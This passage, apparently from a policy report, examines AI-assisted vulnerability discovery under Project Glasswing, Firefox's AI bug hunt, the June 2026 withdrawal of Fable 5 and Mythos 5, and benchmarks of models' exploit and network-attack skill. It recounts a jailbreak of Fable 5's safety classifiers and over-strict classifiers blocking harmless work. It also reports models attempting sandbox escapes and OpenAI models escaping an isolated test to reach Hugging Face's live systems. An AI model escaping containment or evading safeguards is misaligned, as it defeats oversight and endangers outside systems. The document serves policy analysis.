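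The dashboard's numbers also have problems. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked them for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities. The headline figure at the time was 421 patched flaws, but Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If the partners' total of 10,000 serious flaws relied on similar ratings, the true number could be much smaller. In November, three of the totals fell because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

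Garrity also found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Defenders had either rediscovered these flaws or fixed them by accident. Like the 2017 studies, this count leaves out flaws that attackers found and kept secret.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. Anthropic has a fair excuse for the secrecy, since publishing details of unfixed flaws would help attackers, and software makers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its details are published. His complaint about patching is stronger, and the November figures support it.

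### Whether attackers used the extra flaws

Mosk found no evidence that doubling the number of published flaws led to more attacks, even though publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. Relative to the Chinese firms, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds. The share that were zero-days fell by about 70%.

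The share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited fell, but the number did not change. Of the flaws the partners published each month, attackers still exploited about six or seven within three months of publication. With thirteen firms publishing 29 flaws each, that is about 1.7% of the total. If the firms publish twice as many flaws and attackers carry on exactly as before, the share falls to about 0.9%. Most of the drop therefore comes from the increase in published flaws. When an AI model finds a flaw by reading code, it is almost by definition a flaw that nobody discovered through an attack.

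Even the drop in the share is uncertain. Compared with the Chinese firms, the three-month drop is smaller than the one-month drop and could be due to chance. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, the drop is clear over three months but unclear over one. The study has only thirteen treated firms, and Mosk calls the decline suggestive.

The steady number of exploited flaws is more useful, because it suggests that the extra disclosures did not cause a surge in attacks. A standard scoring system rated the new flaws about as likely to be exploited as the old ones. The number of partners' flaws with public exploit code also rose by about two thirds, keeping pace with disclosures. So attackers had more usable flaws but apparently didn't exploit more of them, perhaps because they have limited time and pick the best targets. The counts are small, so they rule out a doubling of attacks but not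 a moderate rise or fall.

Mosk could not show that Glasswing prevented attacks. If defenders were finding the same flaws before attackers did, the number of zero-days should eventually fall, but it had not fallen by the end of the data. Six months is a short time to look for such an effect. Attackers had probably developed most of that summer's zero-days before the launch, and the exploits in the RAND study lasted almost seven years on average. The partners also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to see.

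Two more limits affect all of the study's results. Mosk tracks when a software maker releases a fix but not when anyone installs it, so a partner's customers may be no safer than before if they update slowly. And Anthropic chose the partners, all large American organisations with many engineers. A small company might benefit much less from the same model, and so lose less if it were withdrawn.

### Firefox as an example

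Mozilla's account of its work on Firefox shows in more detail where the gains came from. Mozilla was never a Glasswing partner. It got Mythos Preview through an existing relationship with Anthropic, according to Privacy Guides' *Mozilla Used Mythos to Fix 271 Firefox Bugs* (2026).

That relationship began in February, when Anthropic's researchers sent Mozilla a batch of bugs they had found with an older model, Opus 4.6. This work uncovered 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. People had been testing Firefox intensively for decades, so Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* concluded that other widely used programs probably contained a substantial backlog of bugs that AI could now find. Mozilla then built the pipeline described earlier, using first Opus 4.6 and later Mythos Preview.

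Firefox 150, which came out in April, fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. High severity means that ordinary browsing could trigger the bug. One 20-year-old bug was in the code that handles XSLT, a language for converting documents from one format to another. Firefox kept a pointer to an entry in a table while running a function that could move the table. If the table moved, the pointer led to memory that Firefox had already released, which an attacker might have been able to fill with other data.

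Anthropic points out that 271 is more than ten times what Mozilla had found with Opus 4.6. Mozilla also built and improved its pipeline between the two releases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. The breakdown of all 423 security fixes in April is more helpful. Outsiders reported 41 of them, and Mozilla found another 111 in addition to the 271. About a third of those 111 were found with Mythos Preview but fixed in other releases, a third were found with other AI models, and a third with fuzzing and similar methods.

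So Mythos Preview found roughly 308 of the 423 bugs Mozilla fixed. Subtracting those leaves about 115, a drop of nearly three quarters but still about four or five times as many as in a typical month of 2025. The actual drop without the model would presumably have been smaller, since Mozilla would have run its pipeline with other models and found some of the same bugs.

The Brazilian technology site TecStudio reported in *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) that Firefox's October release fixed 167 flaws Mozilla had found with help from OpenAI's tools. This supports Mozilla's claim that it can swap one model for another. It doesn't show how well the swap would have worked in April or June, when the alternatives were weaker and the easiest bugs had not yet been found.

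Some of Firefox's protection doesn't depend on any model, so it keeps working after a model is withdrawn. In JavaScript, objects can share a template called a prototype, and outside researchers had several times broken out of Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes in the privileged part of the browser. Mozilla froze those prototypes so that nothing could change them, rather than fixing each case separately. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI bug hunt, they found the model's many failed attempts to escape the sandbox this way. The faster release cycle that Firefox adopted in September would also remain useful after a withdrawal, because it gets fixes to users sooner however Mozilla finds the bugs.

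Mozilla's experience also shows that counts of published flaws depend on how vendors group them. Firefox 150 contained 316 fixes for bugs that Mozilla had found internally, including the 271, but Mozilla grouped them under three CVE identifiers. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) say in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that each of these bugs now gets its own advisory, and they warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. If any of the Glasswing partners made a similar change during 2026, it would appear in Mosk's figures as extra discovery. Mozilla is not in the treated group, so its own change doesn't affect the main result.

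Whether this access gives defenders a lasting advantage depends on how many bugs are left. Mozilla is optimistic in *The zero-days are numbered*. It argues that attackers have benefited from a gap between the bugs that machines can find and the bugs that skilled people can find, because an attacker can spend months of expert work on a single flaw while a defender has to worry about all of them. Mozilla says it has not seen any kind of bug that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. If that holds, cheap searching could eventually close the gap. But Mozilla also says it has not finished finding Firefox's hidden bugs, so withdrawing the model now would leave the gap partly open.

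### Outside researchers moved elsewhere

Large software makers have always relied on outside researchers to find some of the flaws in their products, and many pay for each valid report through bug bounty programmes. These researchers did not get access to Mythos Preview, and after April they were competing with in-house teams that had it.

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one of the flaws published in 2024. For each one, Mosk calculated what share of their 2024 findings were in the partners' code, then tracked their reports up to September 2026. Compared with researchers who had no 2024 findings in the partners' code, those whose findings were all in it reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were no more likely than before to go a month without a finding, so they seem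 to have changed targets rather than given up.

This makes sense for someone who is paid by the bug. If Google's own team is going through Chrome with a better tool, a freelancer is more likely to find a bug first somewhere else. It also means firms without the model got some benefit from Glasswing, because experienced people spent more time on their code.

The evidence for the move is weaker than the evidence for the rise in disclosures. These researchers' findings in the partners' code were already declining gradually during 2025, perhaps because Mosk picked people who had been active there in 2024, some of whom would have moved on anyway. They also worked on the code of a fairly small number of companies, so events at one or two of them could sway the result. And the data record the flaws that people got credit for, not the time they spent looking.

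If one of the partners then lost the model, its own team would slow down, and some of the experienced outsiders who used to search its code would be busy elsewhere. The partner could end up with fewer experienced people looking for flaws in its code than it had before it got access. This is an inference, since Mosk studied only firms that gained the model.

The shortfall might be modest. Mosk estimates that each of the 981 researchers who had worked mainly on the partners' code reported about one fewer flaw every two years, or roughly 40 fewer reports a month across all the partners. Meanwhile, total outside reports to the average partner tripled, from about 18 a month to 54, mostly because of people who had no published findings in 2024. These newcomers more than made up for the losses while the partners had the model.

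Whether they would still do so after a withdrawal depends on which AI models they use, if any. Mosk doesn't say how many of them use AI, but they appeared so suddenly that many probably do. They could keep using public models if only a restricted model like Mythos Preview were withdrawn, but also losing a public model they rely on would slow them down at the same time as the partner's own team. The veterans left so quickly that it suggests some would come back, but they would first need to notice that the partner's code was worth searching again.

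## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, two months after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic cut off all customers' access to its two newest models because of a US government order. The US government had never before forced a developer to withdraw a leading AI model. The episode provides limited evidence of how much a withdrawal harms defenders, because the models had been out for only three days and some defenders who lost them still had a close substitute.

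### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. When its safety classifiers detected a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Mythos 5 had no such block on security work, and Anthropic offered it only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

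Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also raised concerns about other companies' models. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and runs Anthropic's models for its cloud customers.

The two sides describe the next day differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

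The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, and both models were unavailable by about 10 p.m.

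The two models came back in stages, on dates given in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government let a set of US organisations have Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, about eighteen days after it was withdrawn. Herrera and Nolan reported on the evening of 18 June that it was still offline and that nobody could say how it would come back, though some websites give that day as the date of its return.

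### Who lost what

Losing Fable 5 affected security work less than the model's reputation suggested. When defenders asked it to look for flaws, most of the answers had been coming from Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. Anthropic had set the classifiers cautiously, so they also blocked many harmless requests, and security professionals were joking on launch day about how strict the classifiers were.

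Defenders did lose Fable 5's general programming skill, which is useful for repairs. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had made a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A model that does this well could save a lot of time on security fixes that need changes in many files. Security teams also use models to detect attacks and automate their monitoring. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, that Fable 5 had looked very promising for that.

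The Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, but the order did not name Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reported that Cisco and Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, confirmed they still had the preview. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to the preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. Partners that kept the preview therefore lost a modest upgrade and a large discount three days after getting them.

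It is unclear how many partners kept their access. About 200 organisations had access to some version of Mythos, but only two publicly confirmed that they had kept it, and Anthropic did not explain how it decided which ones could. Foreign partners were probably less likely to keep access. On 30 June, with the controls lifted, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners and the rest of its American ones.

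The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access that Anthropic had promised but not yet provided. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the offer on 1 June. The EU still had to set up a secure way to use the model, and an official confirmed that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. After the order, ENISA learned that it would not get any. Although heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* lists ENISA among the participants that lost access, the agency had no work under way with the model, so it lost the chance to find flaws later.

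Nobody has publicly documented a repair that stopped because of the withdrawal. The closest account is Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), in which Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, says the shutdown would cut short an early period of experimentation. She also warns that a blunt restriction can slow patching and split teams that include foreign staff. Her concerns are reasonable, but the article names no team that had to abandon a fix.

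Some repairs may still have stopped without public notice, because a company with a known hole in its software has good reason to keep quiet about it, and most of the Glasswing findings were still secret. But three days is also very little time to come to depend on a model. Stamos thought it was lucky that Fable 5 had been out so briefly. He said that if the government had pulled Opus 4.8 instead, company systems would have gone down all over the world.

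Mosk found that the Glasswing partners' disclosures rose most steeply from June onwards. That makes a lasting collapse in their work very unlikely, but it doesn't settle whether the shutdown slowed them either. Published counts lag behind discovery, and some of the partners still had Mythos Preview. The counts might have risen faster without the shutdown, and monthly figures are too coarse to show a dip of two or three weeks. Comparing partners that kept the preview with those that lost it would be more informative, but Anthropic has not published a list of which partners kept it.

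The simple model above suggests that the damage was small. Its original rates were 0.10 a month for defenders and 0.02 for attackers. At those rates, if defenders stopped searching for eighteen days while attackers carried on as normal, the attackers' chance of finding a given flaw first would rise from 16.7% to 17.6%, or about ten more flaws in every thousand. If the team with twenty-five known but unfixed flaws stopped all repairs for the same period, attackers would find about 0.3 more of those flaws before they were fixed. Both estimates assume that work stopped completely, and few defenders can have lost that much.

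### The government's reasons

Anthropic said the order did not explain what the government was worried about. Most of what the public knows comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

On the day of the order, one official gave three reasons for it in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, Anthropic had refused to pause the release, and the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. An official also told Axios that the order covered only Anthropic because no other company's model passed the bar that Mythos had set.

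By then relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House says it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic says the company removed the organisation, a telecoms firm, without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, add that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations and later told officials it had added about 50 more. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

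Officials also complained that Anthropic had not honoured an executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary testing of new models before release. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5.

The fullest statement on the record came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government has not published that evaluation. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have since tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which the order treated as inadequate, and agree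 that both are "extraordinarily strong".

There is a reasonable case for acting quickly against Fable 5. It had all of Mythos 5's hacking ability, and only safeguards blocked its use. A bypass that unlocked very little of that ability could lead to a "universal" jailbreak that unlocked all of it. At launch, Anthropic disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. If attackers had developed one, a month's notice of the shutdown would have given them a month to use the model.

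This argument doesn't work for Mythos 5. Its users were vetted organisations for whom Anthropic had lifted the cyber safeguards, so they didn't need a bypass. Officials may have worried about who had access, but they could have removed the organisations they distrusted, as had already happened with the telecoms firm.

Amazon has not published its report on the bypass. According to Anthropic, the researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to identify a number of flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

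Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result, since it wanted its best product back on sale and had just filed to list its shares. But others reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, an expert on handling software flaws who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the behaviour as the routine work of fixing code and testing the fix. *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Théodore Christakis, cites *New York Times* reporting that some of the officials involved later thought the Amazon report misleading, because GPT-5.5 could do the same things.

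The tests have an unacknowledged limitation. Moussouris says that the researchers used code containing some flaws that were already public and others they had planted. A model may have read about the public flaws during training, so a tie on those is weak evidence of which model is best at finding new ones. The results do support the narrower claim that this bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, but they can't show that the next bypass would be equally harmless.

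### An export rule that stopped everyone

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler said that other departments review licence applications but don't necessarily review these letters, which helps explain how the government could act within a day of Jassy's call.

The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees some factual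 basis for concern about that risk but knows of no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreigner in the world.

The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. It is unclear whether using a model counts as a release, because users of Fable 5 send requests and receive answers but never see the model's parameters or source code. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is generally not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacked that power.

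Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out a possible reply for the government. A rival can ask a model enough questions to train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, so access might, in effect, hand over the technology. But the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can work back from it to the source code. It would be odd to treat distillation more strictly. On 23 June a company that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

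Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised two earlier presidents, told Scientific American that "their real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included," not just by foreign nationals.

Christakis, who thanks Swire for comments on a draft, makes the case in more detail. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to pull the models for all users. When that failed, export control, which restricts access by nationality, was the only power they could use immediately. The main law on economic emergencies requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is for directing what companies make, so it is a poor fit for taking a product off the market. No US agency can recall AI models the way regulators can recall unsafe drugs.

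This explains the treatment of Fable 5 well. It is less convincing for Mythos 5, because the dispute over the telecoms firm was about foreign access, and on 26 June the government let American organisations use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5 remained unavailable.

Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. As written, the order barred a French hospital's security team from using the models but not American criminals. Swire points out that excluding foreign defenders can also hurt the United States, because attackers often get into a company through a less secure partner abroad. Anthropic's shutdown of the models for all users ended the unequal treatment, but it meant that American defenders lost access too. The order took effect immediately, so users had no time to finish their work or move it elsewhere.

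### The open letter

On Sunday 14 June, two days after the shutdown, Stamos published a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. It had more than 40 signatures by that evening and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included security chiefs, researchers and company founders, most of whom would not have seen the Amazon report.

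Stamos and colleagues' *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), hosted at freefable.org, asks the government to lift the controls. It argues that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", that other models can do what alarmed the government, and that Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. It says that taking the best tools from defenders at such a time is dangerous.

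They disagree among themselves about whether governments should regulate AI models at all. If the government does, they want it to:

- base the rules on scientific evaluations, with input from industry and academia
- make them through a democratic process
- enforce them openly and fairly, "with appropriate time given to remediate"
- use them only as far as public safety requires

In context, the request for time to remediate more likely means time for the AI developer to fix a fault in its safeguards before the government acts than time for defenders to finish their repairs. Four members of Congress from both parties raised the same point in a letter published on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked Lutnick whether Anthropic had received the facts behind the concern and a chance to fix the problem, and whether other public models had the same ability. Neither letter includes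 a request to give users time to finish their work if a model had to be withdrawn.

Giving the developer time to fix the bypass would still have helped defenders, who could have kept using the models in the meantime. The bypass would have stayed open while the developer worked on it, but if Anthropic's tests are right, the risk would have been low, because anyone who used it could have got the same results from Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. The risk could have been very high with a universal jailbreak.

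### Can defenders switch too?

The signatories' argument has a problem, because they say both that the withdrawn models aren't special and that the government has taken away "the best models". If other models are as good, attackers and defenders can both use those instead and work nearly as fast, so the withdrawal does little harm to either. If the withdrawn models are much better, defenders lose something important, but the government has a stronger case for keeping the models away from attackers.

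Both statements can be true if they are about different abilities. Many models can find a single flaw in a piece of code or write a short demonstration of it. Searching the whole of Firefox for hours and chaining several flaws into a working attack is much harder. Stamos told Hendrix that Mythos was "almost certainly the best model out there" for finding bugs, and told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that only the Mythos models could turn demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. The bypass involved the ability that many models have, but the order also removed access to the harder one.

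The case against the order is much stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, because only vetted organisations had Mythos 5 and ordinary criminals didn't lose a tool when it was withdrawn. Suppose the rate at which defenders find a flaw falls from 0.10 to 0.08, because they have a fairly good substitute, while the attackers' rate stays at 0.02. If the withdrawal is permanent, the attackers' chance of finding the flaw first still rises from 16.7% to 20%. An attacker who had secretly got hold of Mythos 5 would be an exception. The White House's allegation about China implies something like that, and there had been earlier reports of unauthorised access, but there is no public evidence that anyone was using the model to attack.

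The objection is harder to answer for Fable 5, because most security requests went to Opus 4.8 anyway, and defenders and attackers both still had that model. Critics of the order can reply, with some justification, that switching is harder for defenders than for attackers.

Mozilla's engineers may find it trivial to swap models, but Stamos thinks most companies are not set up for it. Most have no automatic way to send requests to a second provider, and those that do have rarely tested how the second model behaves or adjusted their prompts for it, so companies that switch may get worse results without knowing where. Attackers also have to adjust their prompts, but a failed attempt does them little harm, while a defender who ships a bad patch can break a working product.

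Defenders also need permission to switch models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check their internal policies, promises to customers, limits on where data can go, validation procedures and any industry rules before moving work to another model. A bank might not finish these checks within eighteen days, and might sensibly decide to wait. Government procurement can narrow the choice further. After the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, defence contractors could not use any Anthropic model on Pentagon work, so they could not switch to Opus 4.8 for that work and had not been able to use Fable 5 for it either.

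A developer's terms of use can have the same effect. Heise online reports that JPMorgan Chase, one of the first Glasswing partners, cut off its Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models after Goldman Sachs did the same. Both banks were apparently complying with Anthropic's terms, which in Goldman's case ruled out use in Greater China. The cutoffs were unrelated to the June order, but they show how a law-abiding company can lose a model that a criminal in the same city could reach with a false account. Edgard Capdevielle, the head of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders are bound by policy and attackers are not.

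The rules are likely to matter most for Chinese models. On 16 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that Stamos rated only slightly behind Opus 4.8 on many coding tasks. Companies can run it in an American data centre without sending their code to China, but a bank or a power company may still have rules against Chinese software, or may not trust a Chinese model to write its security patches. GLM 5.2 is also too large to run on ordinary computers.

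American substitutes can also become unavailable. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI announced it would give GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners, after the government asked it to hold back. Defenders who wanted to replace Mythos 5 with GPT-5.6 therefore needed government approval for that too. If officials restrict every American model at this level in the same way, defenders who comply will have to use weaker models or Chinese ones.

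Most of these obstacles are temporary. A company needs to approve and test a second model only once, and afterwards it can switch in hours, so they matter most in the first weeks of a withdrawal. The June shutdown ended before many companies could have finished switching, but also before the delay could do much harm. In a year-long withdrawal, the difference in quality between the models would matter far more than the work of switching.

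### The terms of the return

Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on a list and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Defenders on the list could therefore resume work, but they might lose access before finishing it.

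To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

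It is hard to tell which of these steps persuaded the government. On 30 June, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the Commerce Department. On the first day, an official had said that the government needed to strengthen its own systems before it would unlock the model. The government has not said whether it finished doing so, and Lutnick's letter instead cited progress in the work with Anthropic.

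Anthropic admits that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Those requests now go to Opus 4.8. Moussouris had argued in June that any fix that removed the disputed behaviour would also make the model worse at repairing code. Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce these mistakes. Until it does, Fable 5 is slightly less useful to defenders who use it to fix bugs than it was at its release on 9 June, while attackers can still use weaker models, such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, to get the answers that the Amazon technique produced.

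The withdrawal may also change how other developers behave. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. Security experts told Axios they feared that developers would instead avoid trouble by removing the abilities that defenders use to find and fix flaws. That loss would last longer than an eighteen-day shutdown and be harder to notice, because users would never have had those abilities in the first place.

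## What attackers can use instead

Attackers who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 could have used several other models to get the same results as the disputed bypass. But those results were easy to produce. Building a working exploit and moving through a company's network are much harder, and models differ far more in how well they do these tasks. The best comparisons come from two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI.

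### Two tests of attacking skill

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well a model can turn a known flaw into an exploit. Each task gives the model one of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and the model earns credit for partial progress. According to the technology site TechInformed, the test grades 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any code the attacker chooses.

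The other test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four zones. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI usually gives a model ten attempts and records how far each attempt gets.

ExploitBench resembles what an attacker does after a patch has revealed where a flaw is, and The Last Ones covers what happens after a break-in. Neither test measures how well a model finds unknown flaws, which is what the attackers' rate *a* represents in the simple model.

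### How the models compare

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the two institutes' July 2026 tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The institutes compared it with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, and with a group of unnamed leading US models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives that group's average ExploitBench score. The table adds the scores that Mosk collected for named US models. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

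| Model | Access | ExploitBench score | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models, July 2026 | Hosted | 76% | 28.5 | Up to 7 in 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners | 57% | 22 | 3 in 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Public, hosted | 41% | – | 2 in 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Public, hosted | 38% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Public, hosted | – | 16 | – |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 32% | 17 | 1 in 10 |
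| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 24% | 11 | – |

Suppose some attackers had been using Mythos Preview and lost it in June. If they switched to GPT-5.5, they would keep about 70% of the ExploitBench score and two thirds of the complete runs. If they could get only GLM-5.2, they would keep about 40% of the score and half the steps.

These percentages shouldn't be used in the simple model as the share of speed that attackers keep. Completing half the steps of an attack doesn't achieve half the result, since an intruder who gets stuck at step 11 hasn't taken over the network. Kimi K3's 32% also makes it look more capable than it is. It didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models did so on an average of 20. An expert might be able to finish an exploit that K3 had started, but a beginner probably couldn't.

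The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is also uncertain. In May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected, partly because GPT-5.5 had beaten Mythos Preview on a range of short hacking exercises. The research group Epoch AI thinks comparisons like this misled people. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so a large difference couldn't show up. On harder tests, Epoch AI found the April version of Mythos Preview much better at developing exploits. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second network that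 no model had completed before.

Open-weight models can also be overrated. When GLM-5.2 came out, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) said it matched Opus 4.8 as an agent. That may be right for ordinary programming, but GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, K3 was far more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but solved none of the tasks in Irregular's harder set. It did some relevant research on the security flaws involved but never produced a working result.

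### What the scores leave out

The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards for these tests to measure the most each model could do. An attacker using the public version of GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 has to get past those safeguards first. They tested K3 as Moonshot served it, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would also help with exploit development, and notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

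For an attacker, the practical gap between a public US model and an open-weight one is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests. Withdrawing a public model that already has good safeguards is less useful as a result, since most attackers were getting only part of its ability. This argument is weaker for Mythos 5, whose approved users were not blocked from security work. Someone who stole one of their accounts could have used nearly all of the model's abilities.

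The simulated network is also easier than a real one. Nobody was defending it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had left a route through it on purpose. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody has given it a way in.

Some evidence suggests that the strongest hosted models can do more than this outside a simulation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment that the company believed was isolated. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the models obtained login details, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's poor isolation of the test contributed to the breach.

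### The lag in months

AISI also measures how long open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. It matches a new open-weight model with the leading hosted model that scored about the same, then counts the months between their releases. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

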